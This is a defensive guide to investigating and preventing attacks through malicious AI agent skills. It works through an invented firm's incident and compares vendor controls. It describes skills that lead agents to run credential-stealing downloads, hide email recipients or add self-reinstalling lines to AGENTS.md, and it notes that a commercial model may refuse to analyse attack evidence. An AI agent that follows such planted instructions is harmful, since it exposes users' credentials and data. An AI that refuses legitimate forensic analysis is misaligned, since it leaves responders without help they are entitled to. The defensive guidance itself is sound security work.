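An agent works through the employee's account, so its actions look like the employee's own. If a cloud log shows that an employee's key opened a storage folder, the cause could be the employee, the agent or a thief with a copy of the key. A request from the employee's laptop during an agent session points to the employee or the agent, and the session transcript can usually show which. A request from an unfamiliar address suggests a thief. The team should check the request's origin and the transcript before treating the employee as a suspect.

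The cause may also be a written instruction rather than a program. Investigators have to find the instruction the agent followed and work out how it reached the session, whether through the skill, a linked page or a project file.

Running the skill again may not reproduce the attack, because the same malicious prompt can succeed in one session and fail in the next. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore advise reconstructing events from logs. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accounted for this variation by running each suspect skill three times with an ordinary request and three times with a planted attack.

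If an agent follows an instruction in a share *q* of runs, the chance that *n* test runs all look clean is:

(1 − *q*)^*n*

If an instruction works 40% of the time, three runs will all look clean about 22% of the time, and it takes six runs to bring that below 5%. A harmful rerun is therefore strong evidence against a skill, but a few clean ones don't show that it is safe.

Much of the response is still familiar. An incident with a skill on a laptop usually involves a login to disable and a machine to rebuild, although RockCyber describes AI incidents as having neither. Once a skill has downloaded and run an infostealer, the team also has to handle that infostealer as it would any other.

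### The first alert

The worked example uses the invented firm with 300 staff and 40 unreviewed skills. Ten days ago, the publisher of one of those skills, sprint-planner, added a setup guide with a command that downloads a credential stealer, as in the July campaign. Most of the firm's copies updated automatically.

At 09:10 on Monday, the firm's network monitoring detects a developer's laptop contacting `planner-setup.example`, which a security company had identified as malicious earlier that morning. This is much better evidence than a scanner's warning about a skill, since most such warnings are false. The team isolates the laptop at once.

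By 09:30, the team has confirmed that the setup guide on the laptop matches the hash in the security company's report. According to RockCyber, OWASP's playbook calls for a response within four hours to a confirmed malicious skill, and within one hour if data has been stolen or the skill is widely deployed. At 10:05, the team finds in the network logs that the laptop uploaded data to the same address, so the one-hour target applies.

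OWASP's *Security Metrics & Monitoring* gives the same targets, with a day for medium-severity incidents and a week for low-severity ones. The page also lists average response times, but these look like sample data, so the firm shouldn't use them as a benchmark.

The firm can check its severity rating with another OWASP method, which Meghnagi and colleagues describe. It scores five kinds of impact from 1 to 4 and uses the highest score as the overall rating. Every system at the firm still works, so availability scores 1. The possible theft of cloud keys scores 4, so the incident is rated 4, whereas an average would have understated its severity.

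### Installed, loaded or run

For each machine, the team needs to know how far the attack got:

- **Installed** means that the skill's folder is on the machine.
- **Loaded** means that an agent read the skill's instructions during a session.
- **Run** means that the agent, the employee or another program carried out the harmful step.

These are the records that can answer each question:

| Question | Where to look | What may be missing |
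|---|---|---|
| Did someone install the skill? | Skill folders, lock files and plugin lists | A folder copied by hand won't be in the lock file |
| Did an agent load it? | Session transcripts | The harness may have deleted old transcripts |
| Did the harmful command run? | Commands in the transcript, and process records from the laptop's security software | Process records may name only the harness as the cause |
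| Did data leave? | Web proxy, DNS and firewall logs | The laptop may have been on a home network |
| Did a thief use the credentials? | Audit logs from cloud, source-code and package services | The thief may not have used them yet |

The Terminal history is a poor substitute for a transcript, because it usually omits commands that a program runs by itself.

Harnesses differ in what records they keep and where. In versions from early 2026, Claude Code stored transcripts under `~/.claude/projects`, Codex under `~/.codex/sessions`, and OpenClaw in each agent's sessions folder under `~/.openclaw/agents`. Claude Code deleted transcripts after 30 days by default. With a hosted agent, the firm may have to get the records from the vendor. These details change between versions, so the firm should check them before an incident and extend the retention period if necessary.

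Claude Code and Codex can also send activity records to a central server through OpenTelemetry, a standard for collecting such data, but an administrator has to switch this on. A central copy is more trustworthy than a transcript on the laptop, which malware with the employee's access could change or delete.

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend keeping logs of prompts, outputs, tool calls, searches of company data and the identity behind each request. A shared identifier should link a session's events so that investigators can trace the session from the employee's request to the command and the network connection. According to RockCyber, the Coalition for Secure AI also recommends logging changes to the agent's memory. OWASP's list includes skill invocations, which matter most for deciding whether an agent loaded a skill.

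Prompts often contain personal and confidential information, so the firm should limit who can read the logs, mask sensitive details where it can, and set a date for deleting them.

### Finding every copy

The team searches all 300 laptops for the name sprint-planner and finds it on 26. On 21 of them, the setup guide matches the malicious hash. The other five still have the older, clean version.

A search for the setup guide's hash alone finds the file on three more laptops, where the skill is called team-planner. An employee had adapted the skill and saved it in an internal code repository, and two colleagues had installed it from there. The adapted SKILL.md had a different hash, but the setup guide was unchanged. As in the July campaign, the setup guide's hash is more useful for searching than a skill's name.

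A hash search misses any copy that differs by even one character, so the team also searches skill folders, code repositories, build systems and shared drives for `planner-setup.example`. The search should include disabled skills and backups, because the compromised skill could return to use from either.

Removing the original from a registry doesn't remove these copies. A GitHub fork is an independent copy of a repository and doesn't automatically receive later deletions. Chen and colleagues examined 17,022 skills from the SkillsMP registry and found 107 with credentials written into their files. They report that the credentials were removed from 107 original repositories but remained in more than 50 forks. They also say that 91.6% of such cases were fixed, so somewhat fewer than 107 repositories may have been cleaned.

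Malicious code spread in the same way. The researchers found one payload in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names. It came from a fake trading skill that used the server behind the ClawHub campaign. After someone reported that skill, the maintainers banned its publisher and searched for the skill's name. The search found only four remaining forks.

The firm should block the malicious address on its network and repeat its searches weekly for at least a month. If one of its own skills exposes a credential in a public repository, the firm should revoke the credential, because deleting it from the file leaves it readable in any fork.

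After checking the records for all 29 laptops, the team sorts them into five groups:

| What the records show | Laptops | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The download command ran | 4 | Treat as compromised |
| Records are missing, so the command may have run | 5 | Treat as compromised |
| An agent loaded the skill, but the command did not run | 9 | Remove the skill and check for persistence |
| The malicious version was installed but never loaded | 6 | Remove the skill and check for persistence |
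| Only the clean version was installed | 5 | Remove the skill until someone has reviewed it |

On two of the nine laptops in the third group, the agent proposed the command and the employee refused it. The five laptops with missing records took as much work as the four with a confirmed theft, which is a practical reason to keep better logs.

### Isolating machines and saving evidence

The team disconnects all nine compromised laptops from the network but leaves them switched on, because shutting them down would erase anything held only in memory. It also pauses any agents that use the same employees' access elsewhere, such as on a build server or in a vendor's cloud. Nobody should ask an affected agent to explain what happened or clean up, because the agent could alter the evidence or follow the malicious instructions again.

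RockCyber warns that clearing an agent's poisoned memory before copying it destroys the evidence along with the problem. Before deleting anything, the team saves:

- the whole skill folder, with its file dates and lock file
- session transcripts, and the harness and model versions in use
- memory files and standing instructions, both for the user and in each project
- the harness's settings
- copies of any outside pages that the skill linked to
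- process, network and service logs that might soon expire.

Logs matter because the malware may leave little on the disk. According to Zenity Labs, one version of the July loader deleted its program after 60 seconds. Responders may still find temporary files, especially if they act quickly. These match `.cache-*.mjs` in the Paperclip working folder or `.paperclip_install_*.mjs` in the user's home folder.

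A web proxy that decrypts and stores traffic could have kept a much better record. The July stealer encoded its upload but did not encrypt it separately, and the upload began with a list of the files it had read. Responders with a stored copy could have seen exactly what the attacker took. Most firms won't have a copy, so they will have to assume the attacker took every credential the stealer could reach.

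The team computes a hash of each saved file and records who collected it and when. According to Nelson and colleagues, not every malware incident requires formal legal handling, but the team should still protect the records from changes and limit access to them.

The transcripts may contain credentials. Harnesses pass a program's printed output to the model, so a key that a script prints can end up in the transcript. Chen and colleagues found 520 skills that leaked credentials, 394 of them through printed output. The team should restrict access to the transcripts, search them for keys and add any it finds to the list for revocation.

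If investigators use an AI agent to read the evidence, malicious text in a transcript could steer it. OWASP describes a similar risk in OpenClaw, which once had a flaw that let an attacker write text into logs the agent later read when troubleshooting. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a leading commercial model may also refuse to analyse an attack. They advise arranging access to an alternative in advance, such as an open-weight model in an isolated environment. Investigators should give this model no tools or network access.

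### Revoking credentials in order of harm

The team starts revoking credentials as soon as it confirms the upload, because an attacker may test them quickly, as happened in July. Administrators should work from a machine that never had the skill, because credential-stealing malware on an affected laptop could also take the replacements. They should not give the job to an agent, which could copy the new keys into its transcript.

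The team first lists what the attacker could have reached. On a Mac or Linux machine, the July program checked 71 locations in the user's home folder and 56 in the project folder. The transcript shows which project the agent was working in, and so which project's passwords and keys were at risk.

The sources give no order for revocation. This one is inferred from the damage that each type of credential could do at the firm:

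| Order | Credentials | Why they matter | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company logins and cloud administrator keys | They can create new accounts and keys | Active sessions, new users and new keys |
| 2 | Tokens that change source code, publish packages or deploy software | An attacker could reach the firm's customers | Recent code changes and releases |
| 3 | Database logins and keys to live services | They may open customer data | Large or unusual exports |
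| 4 | SSH keys and other server logins | They lead to more machines | Logins from unfamiliar addresses |
| 5 | Keys for AI services and test systems | They may expose stored files or run up costs | Unusual use and spending |

Another firm might need a different order. If a database login opens medical records, for example, it belongs at the top.

The nine laptops held 108 credentials. At five minutes each, one administrator would need nine hours to replace them all. Working in order of harm would remove the worst risks in the first 70 minutes, because the first two groups contain only 14 credentials.

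Issuing a new key doesn't necessarily disable the old one, and changing a password may leave existing sessions open. The team should end those sessions and confirm that each old credential no longer works. It also has to look for anything the attacker created while they had access, such as a second key made with a stolen administrator's key, which could still work after the stolen one is revoked.

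### Removing persistence and rebuilding

Next, the team looks for changes that could remain after the skill is removed. OWASP points to SOUL.md and MEMORY.md for OpenClaw, and to the settings file and hooks for Claude Code. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments. The team should also check AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, other installed skills, MCP settings, scheduled tasks and authorised login keys. Comparing each file with an older copy is more reliable than searching for suspicious words, because a harmful instruction can look ordinary.

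On one laptop where the skill had loaded but the download command had not run, the team finds a new line in a project's AGENTS.md instructing agents to install sprint-planner whenever it is missing. The employee's agent had saved the change to a shared repository, and six colleagues had since downloaded it. If the team had checked only the nine compromised laptops, agents would have reinstalled the skill.

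The attack can also restart from old sessions. If an employee resumes a session in which the agent read the malicious guide, the guide's instructions may still be in the agent's context. The team saves the transcripts, then closes these sessions and has the employees start new ones.

The firm then rebuilds all nine compromised laptops instead of trying to clean them. The security company's report describes the program that its researchers received, but the attacker's server could have sent the firm a different one. The other laptops don't need rebuilding if their records are complete and the checks find nothing.

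Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. Restoring an employee's whole home folder could bring back the compromised skill and the altered memory files, so the team restores documents and code separately. If the harness keeps skills in a cloud folder, the team has to clean that folder before the rebuilt laptop connects to it.

The firm had never approved a version of sprint-planner, so it has none to restore. Because the publisher added the malware, the firm stops using the skill. If an attacker had taken over an honest author's account, the firm could return to an earlier version after reviewing it. Before employees use any replacement, the firm should check that the copy on every laptop matches the hash of the reviewed version.

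The team reports the skill to the registry and asks GitHub to remove the forks it has found. It closes the incident when none of the old credentials work, repeated searches find no copies, and two weeks pass without contact with the malicious address. Nelson and colleagues ask for a written account at the end, but advise sharing urgent lessons as soon as the team learns them.

### Reporting duties

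A malicious skill can trigger the same legal duties as any other breach. These are the main ones for a firm with customers in the EU and the United States:

| Rule | Who has to report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours after learning of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| NIS2 | Companies in listed sectors, such as energy and cloud services | 24 hours for an early warning of a significant incident |
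| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | Four hours after classing an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | 24 hours for a severe incident that affects a product's security |
| SEC rules | Companies listed in the United States | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material |
| State breach laws | Organisations that hold residents' personal data | Varies by state |

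Lawyers should confirm the current text before the firm relies on this table. In November 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches. The Cyber Resilience Act set 11 September 2026 as the start of its reporting duties. US operators of critical infrastructure should also check the status of the reporting rule under CIRCIA, a 2022 law.

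Meghnagi and colleagues also mention Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. A firm that only uses coding agents probably has no duty under it.

The example firm learned of the upload at 10:05 on Monday, so it plans for a GDPR deadline of 10:05 on Thursday. The July malware collected each user's name and email address from Git, so a similar theft would involve personal data even if no customer records were lost. The theft of names and email addresses alone may pose little risk to anyone. A stolen database login could make the breach much more serious, so the team checks the database logs early. Contracts may also require the firm to tell customers sooner than the law does.

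### A one-hour exercise

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend rehearsing a realistic AI incident. The exercise below mixes discussion with real tasks, because a team may believe it can find a file or revoke a key without ever having tried. Its roles, which RockCyber reports from OWASP's playbook, are a security engineer as leader, a platform administrator, a threat analyst, a communications officer and someone from legal or compliance.

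The day before, an organiser puts a harmless skill on two test laptops and renames it on one. The organiser has an agent load the skill on the first laptop, adds a harmless line to that laptop's AGENTS.md, and creates a test cloud key with no access to anything.

| Minutes | What the organiser reveals | What the team does | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | A laptop has contacted a malicious address | Names a leader and sets the severity | One person is clearly in charge |
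| 5–20 | The skill's name and the hash of one file | Finds both copies and decides whether each was installed, loaded or run | The team finds the renamed copy and the transcript |
| 20–30 | The first laptop has uploaded data | Isolates it and saves the evidence | The team copies the memory files and transcript before deleting anything |
| 30–42 | A list of ten credentials, including the test key | Puts them in order and revokes the test key | The old key no longer works |
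| 42–50 | An employee wants the laptop back | Checks for persistence | The team finds the added line |
| 50–55 | One credential opens customer data | Decides whom to tell, and by when | The team names a deadline and a person responsible |
| 55–60 | Nothing further | Lists what went wrong | Each problem has an owner and a date |

The organiser can add harder questions from SANS, a security training organisation, such as how long the firm would need to replace every credential, including those that programs use, and when it last did so. Another is whether the team could switch to a model it controls if its AI provider refused to examine the evidence.

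Before a second session, the organiser can delete the transcript. The team then has to decide whether the other records rule out a theft, or whether to treat the laptop as compromised and replace every credential on it.

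## Company-wide controls on skills

A company can decide which agent skills its staff may use and limit what an agent can access, whichever skill it follows. It needs both controls because reviewers and scanners miss some malicious skills, and even an isolated agent may hold something worth stealing.

The main AI vendors now give administrators tools to control skills across a company, but the default settings can be looser than a security team would expect. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, for example, employees can by default publish a skill to all their colleagues once it passes an automatic scan.

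### Reviewing a skill before staff use it

Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, lists seven signs of risk. Earlier cases show what they can look like in practice:

| Sign of risk | Anthropic's level of concern | An earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts in the skill's folder | High | The GIF skill that Cherny altered to deliver ransomware |
| Instructions to ignore safety rules or hide actions from the user | High | The email skill that added the attacker as a hidden recipient |
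| References to MCP tools | High | The closest is the Claude Code flaw that let a repository start its own MCP servers |
| Web addresses and network commands | High | The setup guide in the Paperclip copies |
| Passwords or keys in the files | High | The public skills in which Chen and colleagues found credentials |
| Access to files outside the skill's folder | Medium | evilweather, which tried to add a login key to the machine |
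| Directions to run commands or use other tools | Medium | The false prerequisites on ClawHub |

Almost every useful skill includes an instruction for the agent to run something, which probably explains the lower rating in the last row. But the ClawHub attackers needed little more than such an instruction and a link. Anthropic's review checklist partly accounts for this by including the combined risk of skills that both read files and use the network.

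The checklist has eight steps:

1. Read every file in the folder.
2. Run the scripts in a sandbox and compare the results with the skill's description.
3. Look for instructions that override safety rules, hide actions or change Claude's behaviour for certain inputs.
4. Search for network connections.
5. Check for passwords and keys.
6. List every command and tool that the skill tells Claude to use.
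7. Confirm that links lead to the expected domains.
8. Look for ways that sensitive data could leave, including through Claude's replies.

Step 1 would have exposed the malicious command in the Paperclip setup guide, and step 7 would have exposed the false Stitch address in brand-landingpage. Step 4 could have revealed the download in Cherny's GIF skill, though not the ransomware itself. None of the steps would have stopped Plugin4Shell, because the agent could install files other than the ones the reviewer had read.

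Anthropic also advises that nobody should review a skill they wrote. At the invented 300-person firm, a second reader might have noticed the download command in the adapted copy of sprint-planner.

In Claude's publishing process, skills submitted by an organisation's owners (its top administrators) skip review. A firm can add a review for these submissions by keeping its skills in Git, as Anthropic recommends, and requiring a second person to approve each change before an owner uploads it.

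### The register, checksums and pinned versions

Anthropic recommends an internal register that records each skill's purpose, owner, version, dependencies and latest test results. An entry at the invented firm might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Formats the weekly sales report |
| Owner | Sales operations team |
| Version | 4, approved on 12 November 2026 |
| Dependencies | One spreadsheet library, fixed at version 3.1.2 |
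| Latest test | 12 November 2026; correct on five requests out of five |
| Source | Written by staff |
| Hash of the reviewed folder | Begins with `7c1e` |
| Outside addresses | None |

The last three fields are not on Anthropic's list for the register, but a response team would need them to find a compromised skill and decide whether a copy is genuine.

Anthropic advises computing a checksum for each reviewed skill and verifying it at deployment. This would have exposed the swapped files in Plugin4Shell, but not the changed web page behind brand-landingpage.

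In April 2026, GitHub (2026) released `gh skill`, a command that installs skills for several harnesses and can pin them to one version. The command writes the skill's source and version into the installed SKILL.md, so the file's hash no longer matches the original's, even without an attack. A firm that uses the command can take its reference hash from a reviewed copy installed the same way.

Pinning matters most for programs that run unattended. A program that uses the Claude API lists the skills it needs in each request. If the request names no version, the program gets the latest, so a new version from anyone in the same workspace takes effect immediately. For example, if a colleague uploads an unfinished version of an invoice-processing skill at 17:00, a program that runs overnight will use it on real invoices that night. Naming the approved version in the request prevents this.

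Anthropic advises organisations to do a full security review of every skill update and to keep the previous version in case the new one fails. A short list of skills makes this easier to manage. It also makes Claude more reliable, because Claude may choose the wrong skill when too many are active.

### Automatic scanning and what it leaves out

Enterprise customers can have Claude check third-party skills and plugins when someone uploads or edits them. Most scans take one or two minutes. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes three results:

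- **Pass** means that the scan found nothing concerning, and the skill installs normally.
- **Warn** means that Claude could not fully verify the skill. Users can still run it after acknowledging a caution notice.
- **Fail** means that the scan found malicious content, and Anthropic blocks the skill.

An owner, or someone whose role lets them manage the organisation's libraries, can overrule a failed scan by selecting "Allow anyway". Anthropic is introducing this option gradually. The override applies to one version of the skill and removes the notice for everyone with access, so colleagues won't see that the scan failed. Owners can overrule a failed scan of their own upload, which ordinary employees cannot do. A firm could require a second person's agreement and a written reason in the register.

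Scanning is on by default for Enterprise customers who had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. It stays off for companies that had already turned it off, so administrators should check the setting and, if their company uses custom roles, check that scanning applies to each role.

The scan leaves out:

- skills and plugins that were already in the organisation when scanning began
- skills uploaded through the Claude API, including from its web console
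- skills that employees create with Claude
- MCP servers, and skills shared through them
- customers who manage their own encryption keys, have zero data retention, or use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

The last exclusion affects many of the customers with the most sensitive data. They have to rely on human review or another company's scanner. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Skill Security (Preview)* describes a scanner that inspects a skill's files without running them, applies the customer's policy and returns a verdict of "Allowed" or "Blocked". The scanner also gives each package a fingerprint, which a firm could store in its register.

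Anthropic offers its scan for Claude, Claude Cowork (its agent for office work) and Enterprise plugin marketplaces. It does not list the scan as covering skills that developers copy directly from an open registry into Claude Code's folders. Many people would have installed the Paperclip copies this way. Anthropic also warns that passing the scan does not guarantee safety, and other scanners have missed many malicious skills in tests.

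### Sharing skills inside the company

Employees can unintentionally spread a malicious skill among themselves. Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* describes three settings for publishing to the whole company: "Open", "Requires review" and "Off". If an Enterprise customer has not chosen a setting, publishing is "Open" when scanning is on, so the scan replaces a human reviewer, and "Requires review" when scanning is off.

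Under "Requires review", an owner sees every file, the scan result and any changes since the last published version. The author can keep editing a private copy, but colleagues use the approved version until an owner approves another. This setting would be a sensible early step for the invented firm.

Employees can also share skills directly with colleagues without approval. When the author saves a change, recipients get it the next time they use the skill. Someone who stole the author's login could therefore change the instructions for all of them, much as the attacker in the Copilot Cowork demonstration changed one person's skill. Scanning might catch the edit, but an administrator would struggle to see it. The audit log records who shared a skill and with whom, but neither the log nor the inventory shows the contents of users' skills.

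Owners can turn off direct sharing and stop users from creating or uploading skills. These settings govern skills in Claude accounts. Anthropic does not say they apply to skills in a laptop's folders or in a downloaded repository.

According to Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude*, a skill that an employee enables in their account also loads in Claude Code when they sign in with that account. Claude Code checks for changes about every ten minutes. A skill that ran in a container on the website could then run on the employee's laptop with their access to files. Administrators can prevent this by setting `syncClaudeAiSkills` to false in Claude Code's managed settings.

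### What other vendors offer

Other vendors' controls reflect how each company already manages its products. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* describes separate permissions for creating, uploading, sharing, publishing and installing skills, which administrators can assign by role. New plugins are generally off by default for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*.

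Microsoft's *Manage plugins for Copilot Cowork* explains that Microsoft manages these plugins the same way as other Microsoft 365 apps. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* covers a central file of rules for Copilot, including what an agent may do. Google Cloud's *Manage skills* says that Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, keeps skills off until an administrator enables them.

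| Product | Allowed sources | Approval | Scanning | Records | Remote removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise | Owners can stop users creating or uploading skills | Optional owner review before company-wide publishing | On upload and edit, with the exclusions above | Inventory, and a log of sharing | Owners remove a skill from the library |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Administrators choose which roles may upload or install | Administrators choose which roles may publish | On upload; may mark a skill "Needs Review" or "Blocked" | Owner, users and 30-day use of each skill; compliance records where configured | Administrators delete a skill |
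| Copilot Cowork | Administrators allow or block each plugin | Administrators choose who gets it | Validation of plugins in Microsoft's store | Microsoft Purview audit logs | Administrators block a plugin for everyone |
| GitHub Copilot | Plugins only from listed marketplaces | The company decides what its own marketplace contains | None in the managed settings | Activity data sent to the company's own server | Administrators disable a plugin centrally |
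| Gemini Enterprise | Administrators turn skills on or off | Optional administrator approval of sharing | Format checks on upload | A list of users' skills | Administrators suspend, disable or delete a skill |

The checks in the scanning column vary widely. Microsoft's store review includes the skills and connectors in a plugin, but plugins uploaded for testing bypass it. Microsoft's *Deploy organization skills for Copilot in PowerPoint* describes validation of a skill package's structure and manifest. Google Cloud's *Create and manage skills* describes format checks on properties such as file size and description length. A correctly formatted malicious skill could pass structure and format checks like these.

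The removal options also differ. When a Gemini Enterprise administrator suspends or disables a skill, its owner can still update and test it. This is useful for repairing a faulty skill but risky with a malicious one, which the administrator should save a copy of as evidence and then delete. ChatGPT administrators can download a skill before deleting it. Changes to GitHub's settings normally reach Copilot within about an hour, or sooner if the developer restarts it.

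One of OpenAI's permissions lets a member install skills for other people, and ChatGPT can then use those skills automatically. Only a few people should have this permission.

A firm that uses several products has to set up each one separately. Controls can differ even between products from the same vendor. OpenAI warns that skills in Codex may have separate controls from those in ChatGPT.

### Private registries

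Staff have less reason to search open registries if the company offers a private registry of reviewed skills. Such a registry could have kept the Paperclip copies away from most employees, because only a reviewer would have needed to tell getpaperclipai from paperclipai.

With GitHub Copilot, a company can make its own repository the only permitted source of plugins. GitHub added this setting to VS Code and Copilot's command-line tool in June (GitHub, 2026) and to the Copilot app and cloud agent in July (GitHub, 2026). The setting restricts plugins, so it probably would not block a skill that a developer copies by hand or installs with `gh skill`. GitHub does not verify the skills that `gh skill` installs.

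Since 6 November 2026, companies have been able to scan each version of a skill in Google's registry and enforce scanning rules across the organisation, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Registry release notes*. Stored versions cannot be changed, so an author has to submit a new version to alter a skill's files.

The registry also uses prefixes to identify publishers. Google's own skills have the prefix `cloud.google.com`, and those that customers register by hand get `private-`, according to Google Cloud's *Review skill publisher details*. If an employee had registered brand-landingpage there, the prefix would have shown that it did not come from Google, despite its subject, but not whether the employee or a stranger wrote it.

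A private registry is only as good as the review behind it, and brand-landingpage passed one such review on GitHub.

### Isolated machines

The controls on an agent's surroundings don't depend on anyone recognising a malicious skill. In February 2026, soon after the first wave of ClawHub attacks, Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advised companies to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keep it off ordinary work computers. A company that still wanted to try it should:

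- run it on a separate computer or a dedicated virtual machine
- give it its own accounts, with few permissions and no sensitive data
- restrict outgoing connections to destinations that the work requires
- approve each skill installation and pin the approved version
- check the agent's saved instructions for unexpected changes
- reinstall it regularly, and rebuild the machine at once if the agent behaves oddly.

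On such a machine, the ClawHub malware would not have found any employee's browser passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. Checking the saved instructions could have revealed the lines that devinism added to AGENTS.md and SOUL.md. Microsoft recommends backups to make rebuilding quick. A backup of only OpenClaw's workspace folder leaves out the credentials that a backup of its whole folder would include.

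Sophos gives similar advice in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* and expects even experienced companies to struggle to configure OpenClaw safely. Sophos and Microsoft both sell security products, and Microsoft matches its recommendations to its own products. But the attacks on ClawHub support their main advice, which a company can follow without buying anything from either.

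An agent without access to real work is much less useful. Developers want coding agents to read the company's code, so a sandbox on the laptop may be more practical than a separate machine. With GitHub Copilot, administrators can require a sandbox, stop the agent from working if the sandbox isn't available, and prevent users from bypassing it. All three settings matter. For example, if users are allowed to bypass the sandbox, they can turn it off for the rest of a session when a prompt appears.

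A sandbox restricts the commands the agent runs, so it would not have protected an employee who read a false prerequisite on ClawHub and pasted the command into Terminal.

### Narrow credentials

An attacker can steal only the credentials that a machine holds. The Paperclip stealer would have found little of value on a machine that held only one short-lived key to a test project. Cherny's ransomware would also have done less damage if the employee's account had lacked permission to change shared files, though files on the laptop would still have been at risk.

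GitHub lets administrators keep credentials out of Copilot's sandbox. They can stop Copilot from supplying GitHub tokens, block access to the Mac's keychain, and remove automatic access to the settings of development tools. Those settings may contain tokens for publishing packages, which the Paperclip stealer targets.

Narrow credentials give less protection when an agent misuses access it needs, such as the newsletter skill's e-mail access in the Copilot Cowork demonstration.

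### Limits on outgoing connections

A list of approved destinations would have blocked the server behind the first ClawHub campaign and the server that collected credentials in July. If the list had also covered pages that the agent reads, it would have stopped brand-landingpage, unless someone had approved `stitch-design.ai`.

Such a list cannot stop theft through a service that the company has approved, such as OneDrive in the Cowork demonstration.

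GitHub documents two limits for Copilot. Administrators cannot put lists of permitted hosts in the central settings file, so they must deliver them with device-management software. On Windows, the controls depend on programs obeying the proxy settings, which malware can ignore. A firm with Windows laptops should therefore also block connections on its network.

### Human approval

Copilot administrators can require approval every time an agent attempts a chosen action, such as sending code to a repository or contacting a certain domain. The agent needs this approval even if it was approved earlier or is running in the mode that skips prompts. This answers Cherny's objection that one approval of a skill covered everything it did afterwards.

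Users who expected an installation would probably have approved the Paperclip command even when prompted, and the Cowork attacks triggered no approval prompt. Cloud agents often work with nobody present, and when GitHub extended its settings in July, the ban on skipping prompts did not apply to the Copilot cloud agent. Companies should rely more on isolation and narrow credentials for cloud agents.

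### What the controls cost

If the invented firm spent 45 minutes reviewing each of its 40 skills, the first review would take 30 hours. If each skill changed once a month and each change took 15 minutes to read, updates would take another ten hours a month. Keeping only the 15 most useful skills would cut the first review to about 11 hours and the monthly work to under four. These times are assumptions, and they exclude running the three to five test requests per skill that Anthropic recommends.

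Pinning and approval also delay good updates. If an author fixes a security flaw, staff keep using the flawed version until someone reviews the new one. The firm needs a faster route for urgent fixes, with a named person who can approve them.

Tighter settings can also interrupt ordinary work. GitHub warns that builds may fail if administrators remove access to development-tool settings. Once a company sets any rule on permissions, actions that match no rule require approval by default, so a few rules can produce many prompts. Adding sandbox rules to the central settings locks out old versions of Copilot. A company should update its staff's software and test the rules on a small team before applying them widely.

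If the official route is too slow, employees may bypass it, since anyone can copy a skill's folder into a project in a minute. In March 2026, OWASP reported that Bitdefender's data had confirmed that employees were running OpenClaw on company devices without their security teams' knowledge. OWASP doesn't say how many companies or devices were involved, so this is evidence that the practice exists but doesn't show how common it is.

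Microsoft's OpenClaw advice includes searches that can help organisations find unofficial use. One lists the skills installed with ClawHub's command, starting with those on the fewest machines, which might make a look-alike easier to spot. It will miss skills installed any other way, so an organisation also has to search the skill folders.

Staff have less reason to hide what they install if the firm answers requests within a day or two. The firm can also provide a shared, isolated machine with test data and no company credentials, where anyone may try an unreviewed skill. Employees can submit useful skills for review, and the firm can wipe the machine if a skill turns out to be malicious.
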